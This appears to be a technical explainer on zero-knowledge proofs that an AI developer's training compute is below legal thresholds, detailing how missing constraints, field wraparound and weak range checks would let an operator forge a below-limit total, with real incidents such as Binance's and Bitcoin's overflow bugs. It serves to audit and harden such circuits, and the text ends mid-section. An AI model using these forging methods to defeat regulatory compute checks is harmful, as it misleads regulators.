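# Missing constraints and field overflow in zero-knowledge proofs of compute totals

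## How a circuit could prove that a compute total is below a limit

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Most working systems are used on blockchains, where they hide payments or compress many transactions into one short proof. Developers have also built them to check identities and to show that a machine-learning model ran correctly.

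Another use is in AI regulation. Some laws attach duties to an AI model once its training compute, the number of floating-point operations used to train it, exceeds a fixed limit. To check whether a model is over the limit, a regulator would ordinarily need the developer's usage records, which reveal a good deal about how the company trains its models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) sketches an alternative in which the developer accounts for every workload its data centres ran, in a form that protects the details, until the operations add up to the centres' full capacity and leave no room for a hidden training run.

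Each accelerator chip records the work it has done in a usage counter and signs the counter with a cryptographic key. In a threshold proof, the chip operator (the prover) shows the regulator (the verifier) that the counters add up to less than the limit, without revealing any of them.

### Programs compute, constraints check

Proof systems cannot work on ordinary programs. *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer must first express the computation as polynomial equations over a finite field. The field is usually the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a fixed prime number called the field prime. Arithmetic wraps around at p, so with p = 97, 60 + 40 = 3. The fixed set of equations is called the circuit, and each equation is a constraint. The prover fills in the unknowns with private values, called the witness. The verifier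 can see a few values, called the public inputs, and the proof is tied to them.

A very small circuit shows most of what can go wrong. It comes, slightly changed, from Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of security failures in proof systems. The public inputs are X, C and Y, and the claim is that Y equals C times the square root of X. Taking a square root is not a polynomial operation, so ordinary software finds the root s outside the circuit and passes it in as part of the witness. Two constraints then check it:

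s · s = X

s · C = Y

(In the original, X is private. A prover could then pick an X to suit any Y, so the version here makes X public.)

Let p be 97, X be 9 and C be 5. Honest software finds s = 3 and Y = 15, and both equations hold. If the first equation is deleted, the honest software still finds 3 and reports 15, so every test the developer runs with it still passes. But a prover who wants Y to be 1 can submit s = 39, because 39 · 5 is 195, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97, and no remaining equation connects s with X. The square-root routine is correct, but it doesn't protect the verifier, because a dishonest prover doesn't have to run it.

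A circuit with this fault is under-constrained, meaning its equations accept witnesses that the intended computation would never produce. Kolozyan and colleagues trace the fault to the common circuit languages, in which developers write the computation and the constraints separately and have to keep them consistent by hand.

Even with the first equation restored, the example still has a flaw. In this field 94 is the same number as −3, and 94 · 94 leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 97, so s = 94 satisfies the first equation just as s = 3 does. It gives Y = 82, so the verifier would accept both 15 and 82 as answers for the same X and C. This kind of under-constraint, in which the same inputs allow more than one output, is called nondeterminism. A range check fixes it by adding constraints that force a value to be at least 0 and less than a stated power of two. If s must be less than 8,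 then 94 fails and only 3 remains.

The new range check also rejects some valid inputs. An honest prover with X = 64 has the root 8, which the check rejects. The circuit is now over-constrained, meaning that it rejects some honest witnesses. *ZK Circuit Security* (2025), a guide by the security firm Nethermind, describes a similar case, in which a circuit for perfect squares puts an unnecessary 32-bit limit on the root and so excludes valid roots.

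A setup procedure first turns the circuit into a proving key and a verifying key. The verifier then runs a short algorithm on only the verifying key, the public inputs and the proof, and it returns 1 or 0. Soundness protects the verifier because it means that no prover can get a false statement accepted, apart from a chance that Chaliasos and colleagues call negligible. But "false" here means false under the equations from which the setup made the key. If the first equation is missing, the proof system still works correctly, but it proves only that some number times 5 equals Y, which is true of every Y. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes the guarantee in the same terms, saying that a valid proof certifies that "the encoded relation holds". Checking proofs can't show whether the encoded relation is the one the regulator intended, because that depends on the circuit.

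Developers can avoid writing a circuit for each task by running ordinary code on a zkVM, a circuit that can prove that any program written for a fixed instruction set ran correctly. A missing constraint may then be in the zkVM's circuit instead of the application.

### From counter readings to one bit

The circuit proves a total of counters, rather than the training run itself, to reduce the computation needed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of hardware mechanisms, repeats an earlier judgement that zero-knowledge proofs are too inefficient at the scale of whole training runs. A threshold proof grows with the number of chips and readings, not with the number of operations those readings count.

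Such a proof needs chips that meter their own use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists quantities they could meter, including clock cycles, energy, data transfer and multiply-accumulate operations, the basic step of neural-network arithmetic. In a related design in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), system software issues certificates that state an amount of compute, for instance in chip-hours. The verifier already knows roughly how many chips the prover owns, so the prover can account for all of them only by disclosing every certificate.

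Suppose each chip signs its counter at the start and end of a reporting period. The public inputs are the legal limit, the period, and a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list of registered chips and their public keys. Everything else is part of the witness. The proof takes six steps.

1. The operator enters the readings and their signatures for each chip. At this point they are bare claims, since a prover can enter any number it likes.
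2. Constraints check the signatures. They repeat, as equations, the algorithm that tests whether a signature matches a reading and a key, and they check that the key is on the registered list. Nethermind describes the attack that follows if the second check is absent: the prover generates a key pair of its own and signs whatever it wants. The signed message must also include the chip's identity and the date, or an operator could present the reading of an idle month twice.
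3. The circuit turns readings into usage. It subtracts the first reading from the last and multiplies by a rate, such as operations per clock cycle.
4. It adds the usage up, with one equation per chip: new running total = old running total + this chip's usage. All of this happens in the field, so a large enough sum wraps past p to a small one.
5. It compares the total with the limit. Numbers in a field have no order (96 and −1 are the same thing when p is 97), so "less than" has to become a set of equations, usually a range check on the difference. Even "X is not zero" takes a trick: the prover supplies a number H, and the circuit checks that X · H = 1, which no H can satisfy if X is zero.
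6. One bit comes out. The regulator runs the verification algorithm and learns that the total is below the limit, or that the proof has failed.

The circuit needs constraints on the links between steps as well as on the steps themselves. If no equation forces step 3 to use the readings that passed the check in step 2, the operator can submit real signatures on real readings and then add up different numbers. A simpler way to cheat is to leave out a chip, which lowers the total, so the circuit must also show that every registered chip appears. Counting a chip twice raises the total and so harms only the operator. The circuit cannot detect chips that were never registered.

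Step 3 involves difficult judgements. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models give a hardware-based formula for training compute, C = N · L · H · U, where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the chip's peak speed and U the average utilisation. In one of their examples, a model is trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, at an assumed utilisation of 50 percent. The total is 6.5 × 10^23 operations. At the same rate, 10,000 such chips would reach 10^25 in about 23 days. If a circuit uses this formula with U as a witness value, and no constraint ties U to something the chip signed, the operator can set U to 1 percent instead of 50 and cut the total fiftyfold.

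Even a perfectly constrained sum of counters may not equal the total that counts legally. Chips often repeat operations in training to save memory, and under the Commission's guidelines a provider need not count this recomputation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 operations for which the chips perform 1.5 × 10^25. At that ratio, an operator with a legal total of 8 × 10^24 would have counters showing 1.2 × 10^25, so its honest attempt to prove a total below 10^25 would fail. The counters also include everything else the chips did, such as answering users' queries. This hardly matters for a small operator, because if the total across all its chips is below the limit, no single run on those chips can be above it. But a frontier developer's total workload will exceed the limit whatever it trains, so it would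 have to prove which operations belonged to which model, and that requires much more than a sum.

### What a false proof gains and a failed one costs

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, says that a provider might evade the EU's rules by under-reporting the compute behind a model or by not declaring a training run at all. A faulty threshold proof would help a provider under-report. A provider whose reported total stays below the threshold escapes the duties to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure its systems. Because the proof hides the counters by design, the provider can also conceal the evidence of cheating, whereas a spreadsheet of false figures would give an inspector something to question.

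An over-constrained circuit can prevent honest operators from proving that their total is below the limit. Suppose a circuit allows 48 bits for a clock-cycle counter. A chip running at two billion cycles a second passes 2^48 after about 39 hours, and from then on its operator cannot produce a proof, however little the chips have done in total. To the regulator, that operator looks just like one that has crossed the limit and will not admit it. Honest operators tend to find such faults quickly because their proofs stop working, whereas a missing constraint does not make honest proofs fail.

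### The limits in force

As of December 2026, under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and so to pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can change this figure by delegated act. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

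In the United States, the 10^26 figure comes from state laws. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to companies that have trained a model with 10^26 operations, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The final version of New York's RAISE Act covers the same models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as "substantially harmonized". The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force, and DLA Piper (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date for both.

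A developer may train a model of any size, but it takes on duties if it crosses one of these thresholds.

For a circuit, what matters about these figures is their length in bits, because range checks and machine words come in powers of two.

| Quantity | Operations | As a power of two |
|---|---|---|
| Largest value of a 64-bit machine word | 1.8 × 10^19 | 2^64 |
| One H100 at peak speed for a year | 3.1 × 10^22 | 2^74.7 |
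| EU line | 10^25 | 2^83.05 |
| California line | 10^26 | 2^86.4 |

In binary, 10^25 has 84 digits and 10^26 has 87. Neither fits in the 64-bit numbers that ordinary software uses for counting. A 64-bit counter tracking every operation on one H100 at peak speed would fill up in a little over five hours.

None of these laws names a zero-knowledge proof as evidence of a compute total. The EU's rules come closest to leaving room for one. The Commission's guidelines let providers estimate training compute by any method, so long as the result is in their best judgement accurate to within 30 percent, and expect them to document their assumptions. A threshold proof could in principle support such an estimate, though the guidelines don't require that much precision. Erben and colleagues discuss several ways a regulator might verify compute, including comparing multiple estimates, data from cloud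 companies, customer identification, whistleblowers and inference from a model's performance. Their list does not include zero-knowledge proofs. The scheme on it closest to signed counters is on-chip activity logs that regulators inspect, and they write that this technology "is not available yet". The American statutes rely on published safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, but the audit provisions do not apply until 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the audit as the main way the state goes beyond the other two.

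Under the EU's notification duty, a provider must give the Commission evidence when its model has crossed the 10^25 threshold or is going to. A provider whose model stays below the threshold has no standing duty to prove it, so under current law a threshold proof would most likely be used to answer a regulator who already has doubts and has used its power to request information.

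## How a sum of counters wraps around the field prime

A threshold proof adds up the counters with just one equation per chip. The largest numbers in a field behave as negative numbers, so an operator who can enter one of them as a counter can bring the total down to any figure it likes.

Take a small field with p = 251, a limit of 50, and an operator whose two chips have true counters of 40 and 30. The true total is 70, so an honest attempt at a proof fails. Suppose the circuit has a third slot, meant for another chip, and the operator enters 226 there:

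40 + 30 + 226 = 296 = 251 + 45

In the field, the total is 45. The circuit subtracts 45 from the limit of 50 and gets 5, so the proof verifies. The number 226 acts as −25 because 226 + 25 equals the field prime, 251, which wraps to zero. The third slot therefore subtracts 25 from the total. Any other value from 181 to 231 would also have worked, giving a total between 0 and 50.

A range check on each slot prevents this. With 6 bits, a slot can hold only 0 to 63, so the circuit rejects 226. Three slots then add up to at most 189, which is less than 251, so the sum cannot wrap.

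Without the range check, the three slots still allow only one total, 45, so tools that search for nondeterminism miss this fault. The equations correctly describe addition in the field, but the legal limit applies to the ordinary integer sum.

Checking most of the slots doesn't help much. *Prio* (2017) describes a system in which several servers add up users' private data. It starts from a simple scheme where each user holds a single bit. The sum is correct as long as p is larger than the number of users, but one malicious user can ruin the sum by submitting a random field element instead of a bit. The problem is worse in a threshold proof, because the operator fills in every slot and knows exactly which number will produce the total it wants.

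### Large fields and small ones

Many blockchain proof systems use the BN254 field, whose prime has 254 bits and is about 2.2 × 10^76. No honest compute total comes close to this prime, because reaching it would take about 7 × 10^53 H100s running at peak speed for a year. A sum of counters in this field therefore wraps only if the prover makes it wrap.

An operator can hide a true total of 3 × 10^26, three times California's limit, by entering p − 2.1 × 10^26 in a spare slot. The total wraps around to 9 × 10^25, leaving an ordinary-looking gap of 10^25 below the limit.

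Tests are unlikely to reveal the missing range check, even with dishonest inputs. If a tester fills the spare slot with random field elements, the final comparison rejects nearly all of them, because only about one in 10^50 produces a sum close enough to a plausible total. The circuit therefore appears to catch bad values, but a prover can use a single subtraction to find one that passes.

Zellic's audit finding *Lack of wraparound protection in circuits* describes this fault in a payment system where users split and join hidden amounts. The circuit checked that the total going in equaled the total coming out. A user could put nothing in and create two outputs, one of any amount a and the other of p − a. These add up to p, which is zero in the field, so the check would pass. According to Zellic, an attacker could have drained all the assets the system held. The project has since fixed the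 fault.

In a small field, an honest operator can wrap the total without meaning to. BabyBear, a field that several zkVMs use, has the prime 2,013,265,921, which is just under 2^31. Suppose a circuit counts in units of 10^15 operations, and an honest operator has used exactly 10^26 operations, or 10^11 units. The sum wraps 49 times:

10^11 − 49 × 2,013,265,921 = 1,349,969,871

The circuit's total is then about 1.35 × 10^24 operations, 74 times too low. The EU limit of 10^25 operations, or 10^10 units, also wraps, to 1,946,936,316 in this field. The circuit's total is 1,349,969,871 units, so a developer at ten times the EU limit would appear to be under it even with every counter reported truthfully.

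### When the sum is safe

Let the circuit have N slots, each with a range check of b bits, and let L be the limit. Each value is then at most 2^b − 1, so the sum is at most N × 2^b − N. It stays below p, and therefore equals the true sum, whenever

N × 2^b ≤ p

Zellic recommends a version of this for two numbers, keeping each no larger than (p − 1)/2. Summa, a project for proving that a cryptocurrency exchange can cover its customers' balances, applies the same idea to a long list. If 2^28 customers each hold the largest possible 64-bit balance, the total has only 92 bits, far short of a 254-bit prime. Summa's circuit keeps a running sum with one equation per row, as a threshold circuit would. It doesn't range-check the running sum, and doesn't need to, because the balances are range-checked and their number has a known maximum.

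The range check on the gap, L minus the total, needs a condition of its own. Let it allow k bits, where 2^k is greater than L so that every honest total passes. (A total exactly equal to the limit passes too. Under the EU's rule that is correct, and a strict "less than" would use L − 1.) If the total exceeds the limit by some amount e, the gap is −e, which in the field is p − e. The range check rejects it only if p − e is at least 2^k. Since e is always less than N × 2^b − L, every excessive total fails if

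N × 2^b + 2^k ≤ p + L

The toy circuit meets this condition with a 6-bit check on the gap, because 192 + 64 = 256 and p + L = 301. With a 7-bit check the left side is 320, and the circuit is unsafe. For example, three counters of 63 have a true total of 189, so the gap is 50 − 189 = −139, which is 112 in the field. A 7-bit check accepts this because it allows values up to 127. The operator has used almost four times the limit, even though every counter is in range and the sum never wrapped. *Context-Binding Gaps in Stateful Zero-Knowledge Proximity Proofs* (Ootani, 2026) describes a similar problem in proofs that a person is within some radius of a place. When the person is too far away, the squared radius minus the squared distance wraps to a huge field element, and a circuit with no range check on the difference can still accept.

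The table applies the condition to the toy field and to two real ones, with L = 10^26 operations in the last two rows.

| Field | Unit | Slots (N) | Bits per slot (b) | Bits for the gap (k) | N × 2^b + 2^k | p + L | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 251 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 256 | 301 | Yes |
| p = 251 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 320 | 301 | No |
| BN254 | 1 operation | 2^20 | 80 | 87 | about 2^100 | about 2^253.6 | Yes |
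| BabyBear | 10^18 operations | 2^17 | 13 | 27 | 1.21 × 10^9 | 2.11 × 10^9 | Yes |

BN254 leaves room for large slots. An 80-bit slot holds nearly 39 years of work by one H100 at peak speed. BabyBear can also work, but only with coarse units and little room to spare. It can fit 131,072 chips, each with at most about 96 days of peak use, which is just enough for a quarterly report.

A range check can also have an upper bound that is not a power of two. IETF's *VDAF* (2026), a draft internet standard for computing private sums, encodes each measurement as a list of zeros and ones with fixed weights. The weights are powers of two except for the last, which is chosen so that they add up to the largest value allowed. For a maximum of 50, the weights are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 19, so no choice of zeros and ones gives more than 50. A threshold circuit that applied this encoding to the total instead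 would not need to compute a gap, so it would only have to satisfy N × 2^b ≤ p.

Only the range checks let the circuit's equations be read as equations about whole numbers. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) makes this explicit by dividing its security argument into a field layer and an integer layer. A wrap is harmless in the field layer because no step there treats a value as a whole number. The integer layer relies on range proofs for the same hidden values.

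### How a free value gets in when chips sign their readings

A chip's signature prevents the operator from altering a reading. But the circuit adds up usage figures, which it derives from readings, and some of those figures may not come from a signed reading.

A circuit has a fixed size, so one built for 2^20 chips must also accept operators with fewer. Each chip slot therefore needs a switch that turns off the signature check when the slot is empty. If the switch does nothing else, the operator can write any number in an empty slot. *Full Implementation of Proof of Solvency for CEX based on Customized IOP*, a design note for exchanges, points out that an exchange could put negative balances in its padding entries, because no customer would check them. Summa's *Attack Vectors* describes the related trick of adding invented customers with negative balances. Its remedy is a range check, which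 also prevents the sum from passing the prime.

A threshold circuit should multiply each slot's usage by its switch, so that an empty slot contributes zero. It also needs a constraint that forces the switch to be 0 or 1. Otherwise an operator could set the switch to −1 for a real chip, which would subtract that chip's signed usage from the total.

The EU's rules let providers leave recomputation out of the total, so a circuit might subtract a deduction from each chip's usage. Suppose a chip has used 30 units and the operator claims a deduction of 55. The chip's net usage is then −25, which cancels 25 units of other chips' usage in the total. A range check on each chip's net usage prevents this. Checking only the final total is not enough, because the other chips' usage can keep it positive. zkSecurity's *Underconstrained Comparison Can Be Exploited to Drain Funds* describes the same effect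 in a trading system with hidden balances, where a faulty comparison allowed trades larger than the user's balance, and the balance then wrapped around to a number close to the size of the field. Even with the range check, an operator could deduct all of a chip's usage, so the chip would also have to sign the amount of recomputation.

**Unit conversion.** Converting operations into larger units requires division, which a circuit can check only by multiplying back. The prover supplies a quotient q and a remainder r, and the circuit checks that the value equals q × B + r, where B is the size of the unit. In the toy field, with a value of 70 and B = 10, the correct values are q = 7 and r = 0. If r has no range check, the operator can enter q = 0 and r = 70, and the usage counts as zero. If r must be below 10 but q has no range check, the operator can enter q = 232 and r = 9, because 2,329 leaves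 a remainder of 70 when divided by 251. In the sum, 232 then behaves as −19. In the BN254 field, with B = 10^15, the only negative quotients the operator can produce this way are around −10^61 or lower, which the check on the gap would reject, but a small field doesn't provide this protection.

An operator who chooses how often to take readings can hide compute if the circuit rounds each reading down. An H100 at peak speed does 0.89 × 10^18 operations in fifteen minutes, so if the circuit counts in units of 10^18, readings every fifteen minutes would give a total of zero. Rounding up removes the incentive to take readings more often. In a large field, a designer can avoid converting to larger units by counting single operations.

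If a counter restarts from zero between the start and end readings, for example after a reboot, the difference between them can be negative. Suppose a chip starts the period with 3.1 × 10^22 on its counter after a year at full speed, then resets and does another 10^21 operations. Its computed usage is −3 × 10^22. Ten thousand such chips would lower the total by 3 × 10^26, and all their readings would have valid signatures. An operator who can reboot its own chips can lower its total this way at any time.

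A range check on the difference rejects the negative usage, but it also prevents an operator from completing a proof after an innocent reboot. In a better design, the chip signs a closing reading and a count of its resets before each reset, so that the circuit can add up the usage from each period between resets. A crash may leave no closing reading, and the regulator would need a rule for that case, such as counting the chip as fully used during the gap.

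A counter can also restart because it is full. A 64-bit register that counts single operations fills in about five hours at 10^15 operations a second, so it would wrap about 140 times in a 30-day reporting period. The difference between the two signed readings would then be at most 1.8 × 10^19 operations, even though the chip had done 2.6 × 10^21. If the end reading is larger than the start reading, the difference is positive and in range, so no constraint on it can reveal the problem. The chip therefore has to count something slower, such as clock cycles, which would take 292 years to fill a 64-bit counter at two billion cycles a second.

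### Totals in several limbs

A designer who wants fine units in a small field can split each number into limbs, which are digits in a large base such as 2^16. A total of 10^11 units has 37 bits and fits in three limbs. To add usage u to a running total t and get a new total s, the circuit adds limb by limb and carries, as in long addition:

t0 + u0 = s0 + 2^16 · c0

t1 + u1 + c0 = s1 + 2^16 · c1

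t2 + u2 + c1 = s2

The prover supplies the new limbs and the carries c0 and c1. Each limb needs a 16-bit range check, and each carry must be 0 or 1. If the circuit checks the limbs but doesn't constrain the carries, the limbs don't prevent the total from wrapping around the field prime. Multiplying the second equation by 2^16 and the third by 2^32, then adding all three, cancels the carries and leaves only the requirement that the new total equal t + u in the field. For example, if t and u are both 5 × 10^10, the prover can enter the limbs of 1,349,969,871 instead of those of 10^11.

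Private aggregation protocols need the same kind of check when they move a number from one field to another. In the *zk-DEAP* protocol (Ramanan, Haldeman and Apthorpe, 2026), the circuit handles the reduction with an explicit carry, whose bit width depends on the range of the inputs. Subtraction needs a check on the borrow. zkSecurity's *Audit of Lighter's Exit Hatch*, a review of a blockchain trading platform, covers a change that makes the platform's big-number subtraction return and check the borrow, to prevent underflow in switched-off parts of the circuit.

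The cryptocurrency exchange Binance made an error of this kind in a deployed system that closely resembles a threshold proof. In February 2023 it began to publish zero-knowledge proofs about the totals its customers held and owed, without revealing individual accounts. Four days after the announcement, Ciattaglia, Barwikowski and colleagues (2023), in *Binance zk-SNARKs Proof of Solvency*, reported a critical fault. For each asset, the circuit packed three numbers into one before hashing it:

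equity × 2^128 + debt × 2^64 + price

The circuit range-checked the equity and the debt but not the price. A debt of 2 with a price of 3 therefore packs into the same number as a debt of 1 with a price of 2^64 + 3. The circuit handled customers in batches of 864 and linked each batch to the next by the hash of the packed number. An exchange could therefore change the price and the total debt between batches without changing the hash. It could then add a batch of fake customers with huge debts, covered by one coin at an enormous price, and so reduce the assets it had to show.

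The debt total also had no range check after the addition, so two debts of 2^63 would overflow into the equity figure. Ciattaglia and colleagues rated this less serious because an exchange would gain nothing from it. Binance fixed both faults promptly. But the proofs from before the fix were not evidence that the totals were right, since a manipulated proof would have looked the same as an honest one.

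### Bitcoin, August 2010

Integers in ordinary software wrap at the limit of a machine word instead of at p. Programs inside a zkVM can have this fault, and Bitcoin once did. According to Bitcoin Wiki's *Value overflow incident*, users discovered on 15 August 2010 that block 74638 contained a transaction paying 92.2 billion bitcoins to each of two addresses, although Bitcoin's rules limit the total supply to 21 million.

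The software stored amounts as signed 64-bit integers, in units of one hundred-millionth of a bitcoin. The largest such integer is 2^63 − 1, and adding 1 to it wraps around to −2^63. An answer on Bitcoin Stack Exchange reconstructs how the transaction passed the checks. Each of the two payments was 9,223,372,036,854,277,039 units, just under the maximum, so each passed the test that payments are not negative. Their sum wrapped to −997,538. The software then calculated the fee as the input minus the sum of the payments. The input was half a bitcoin, or 50,000,000 units, so the fee came to 50,997,538, and the software accepted the transaction because the fee was positive. Including the part of the fee that exceeded the input, the transaction created exactly 2^64 units of new money, which is the number of values a 64-bit integer can hold.

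The two payments broke the no-wrap condition because their sum exceeded 2^63 − 1, the largest value the word could hold. A new version of the software, released within five hours, rejected payments whose sum overflowed and any single payment above 21 million bitcoins. That cap is a range check of about 51 bits, and it would take more than 4,000 payments at the cap to overflow the word. Some computers kept building on the bad block, but the corrected chain overtook theirs at block 74691, and the false coins no longer existed.

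Bitcoin recovered quickly because its amounts, unlike the counters in a threshold proof, are public. Anyone could see a payment of 92 billion bitcoins, and the network could discard the block and start again from the one before it.

### The cost of range checks

Range checks add much more work to a proof than the single equation that adds a counter to the total. In the simplest method, the prover supplies the counter's bits, with one equation per bit to force each to be 0 or 1 and one more to rebuild the number from them, so an 80-bit counter needs 81 equations. Lookup tables reduce this work. Summa splits a 64-bit balance into four 16-bit pieces and checks that each appears in a table of all the numbers from 0 to 65,535. Each check still takes four columns of witness values, compared with one for the balance and one for the running sum.

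In other applications, such checks take up a large share of the circuit. In *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that range checks and similar tests made up as much as 48.7 percent of the constraints in circuits that prove a neural network's output. Many were redundant because other constraints already implied them. Their tool removes a check only if it can derive the same bound from the remaining constraints. It cut proving time by 33.4 percent on average and by up to 72.8 percent, which explains why designers are tempted to remove such checks by hand.

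Removing redundant range checks by hand is risky because each of two checks may be redundant only while the other is in place. Xue and colleagues give the example x + y = 10, with x and y each between 0 and 10. Either check follows from the equation and the other check. With both removed, x = 236 and y = 25 satisfy the equation in the toy field, since their sum, 261, equals 10 modulo 251. The same applies to a threshold circuit, where the total and the gap must add up to the limit. If the gap has a tight range check, a separate check on the total adds nothing, but a circuit with neither check no longer enforces the limit.

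Other optimizations have also introduced vulnerabilities. For example, Summa tried a design without the running-sum columns and found that a prover could then shift amounts between currencies while keeping the overall sum the same.

Chaliasos and colleagues note that many applications keep their circuits small by moving some range checks into ordinary code outside the proof. That works for public inputs, because the verifier's software can read them. A regulator could check the limit this way, but the proof hides the counters, so their range checks have to stay in the circuit.

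For a threshold proof, the saving would be small anyway. Range checks for 100,000 chips, at 81 constraints each, would take about 8 million constraints, and Xue and colleagues worked with circuits of up to 25.3 million. The signature checks on the same readings would add far more, since each usually takes thousands of constraints. An operator would also need to produce such a proof only once per reporting period.

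## Range checks and comparisons that accepted wrong numbers

After adding the counters, the circuit has to compare the total with the limit. Developers usually take this comparison from a library, and several documented faults come from library comparisons or from how developers used them.

### Bit decomposition

Most comparisons begin by splitting a number into bits, as the simplest range check does. Circomlib, the standard library for the common circuit language Circom, does this with a circuit named Num2Bits(n). The circuit also works as a range check because its constraints reject any number too long for n bits. RareSkills' *AliasCheck and Num2Bits_strict in Circomlib* gives the example of n = 4 and an input of 17. No four bits satisfy the equations, so the prover cannot make a proof, rather than the circuit dropping the extra bit and turning 17 into 1.

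This protection depends on 2^n being smaller than p. In the toy field with p = 251, eight bits can hold numbers up to 255, so the number 3 has two valid forms, 00000011 and 11111110. The second is binary for 254, which equals 3 in the field. Developers call this second form an alias. With eight bits, each number from 0 to 4 has one.

In the BN254 field, aliases appear at 254 bits. At that length, every number below about 7 × 10^75 has a second form. That range is almost a third of the field and includes every realistic compute total or limit. Circomlib has a separate strict circuit for this length, which also checks that the bits represent a number below p.

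### LessThan and its unstated condition

Circomlib's LessThan(n) comparison takes two inputs, a and b, and should output 1 if a is less than b and 0 otherwise.

1. An assertion stops the developer from compiling the circuit with n above 252.
2. The circuit computes s = a + 2^n − b.
3. Num2Bits(n + 1) splits s into bits.
4. The output is 1 minus the top bit of s, the one worth 2^n.

Suppose n is 6. With a = 40 and b = 50, s is 54, its top bit is 0, and the output is 1. With a = 60 and b = 50, s is 74, its top bit is 1, and the output is 0. The method is correct whenever a and b both fit in n bits, because s then lies between 1 and 2^(n+1) − 1 and is at least 2^n exactly when a ≥ b.

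But the circuit does not check that a and b fit in n bits. The assertion in step 1 checks only n, to prevent aliases, and zkSecurity points out that assertions in circom add no constraints to the circuit. Step 3 limits the size of s, and so the difference between a and b, but not a and b themselves.

Take a limit of 10^26, which needs n = 87, and a total of p − 5:

s = (p − 5) + 2^87 − 10^26 = 2^87 − 10^26 − 5, or about 5.5 × 10^25

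The p disappears because the arithmetic wraps around at p. The result is below 2^87, so its top bit is 0 and the circuit outputs 1, meaning that the total is less than the limit, even though p − 5 is about 2 × 10^76 as an ordinary number. The circuit also accepts every other total from about p − 5.5 × 10^25 to p − 1. Reversing the comparison to check that the limit is not less than the total doesn't help, because p − 5 passes that check too.

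A larger n makes the fault worse. With n = 252, about a third of all field elements count as less than the limit, though random tests would expose the fault quickly.

In a threshold proof, the total can land in that range only if something subtracts from it, such as an unchecked empty slot or a negative usage figure. Range checks on every slot, together with the no-wrap condition, prevent this. They can also make the 87-bit condition unnecessary. The BN254 design in the previous section allows totals of up to about 100 bits, but with a total that long, s would not fit in 88 bits, so the operator could not produce a proof. A range check on the total alone would catch p − 5 but miss a sum that wrapped to a value within the allowed range.

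*Circomspect has more passes!* (2023), a post by the security firm Trail of Bits, works through the same fault in a private payment system. A user with a balance of zero tries to withdraw p − 1 tokens. The circuit uses LessThan(64) to compare the amount with the balance plus 1. This makes s equal to 2^64 − 2, so the withdrawal passes. An earlier guide to such faults by the research group 0xPARC recommended LessThan as the remedy in an almost identical example. The group's *ZK Bug Tracker*, a public list of faults in zero-knowledge software, now recommends checking the bit length of both numbers first.

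Poor documentation makes these mistakes more likely. Veridise's *Auditing Report* (2022) on a 0xPARC library for large-integer arithmetic found that the documentation for some circuits omitted assumptions about their inputs, and warned that developers who misused the circuits could cause critical faults.

In January 2023, enricobottazzi (2023) proposed a safer comparison for circomlib in *add SafeLessThan template to comparators with range checks over inputs*. It added a range check on each input, which took 504 constraints in the first version. A reviewer pointed out that n bits per input would be enough. Another participant suggested using two constraints, one for each input, but a third replied that this only assigned a value without constraining it, so the input could still be any length. In September 2025 a user was still asking when the library would adopt the change.

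Developers have kept making this mistake. Arman Kolozyan reported missing range checks in a SHA-256 hash circuit from the identity project Self. The circuit uses circomlib comparisons to check that a message does not exceed the maximum length and that an index is within bounds. A threshold circuit that hashes signed readings would need similar comparisons.

### Dark Forest

Dark Forest is an online strategy game in which players hide the locations of their planets. A player publishes only a hash of each planet's coordinates, x and y, and proves in zero knowledge that the planet lies inside the game world. The circuit checks that x² + y² is less than r², where r is the radius of the world.

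Squares can wrap around the prime. In the toy field, with a radius of 5, a planet at x = 16 and y = 0 should fail, because 16² = 256 is more than 5² = 25. But 256 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 251, so the planet passes.

Dark Forest's developers anticipated this and added a range proof to keep each coordinate within about 2^32 of zero. For a bound B, it used LessThan to check that B + x was not less than 0 and that 2B was not less than B + x, but it didn't check the bit length of B + x. The cryptographer Daira Hopwood noticed the missing check. According to Trail of Bits, it allowed players to colonise planets far outside the playing field.

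Neither the developers nor *ZK Bug Tracker* gives a worked attack, and the current version of LessThan doesn't seem to allow one. If B is fixed, the first check forces B + x to be between 0 and 2^n − 1, and the second then rejects anything above 2B. An attack would work against a version of LessThan that split s into more than n + 1 bits. The output depends only on the bit worth 2^n, so a huge number with the right value in that bit would pass both checks.

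The developers fixed the circuit by splitting both x and the bound into bits before comparing them. No published account reports that a player exploited the fault, but other players could not have seen a planet outside the world because locations are secret.

### Two forms of the same number in gnark

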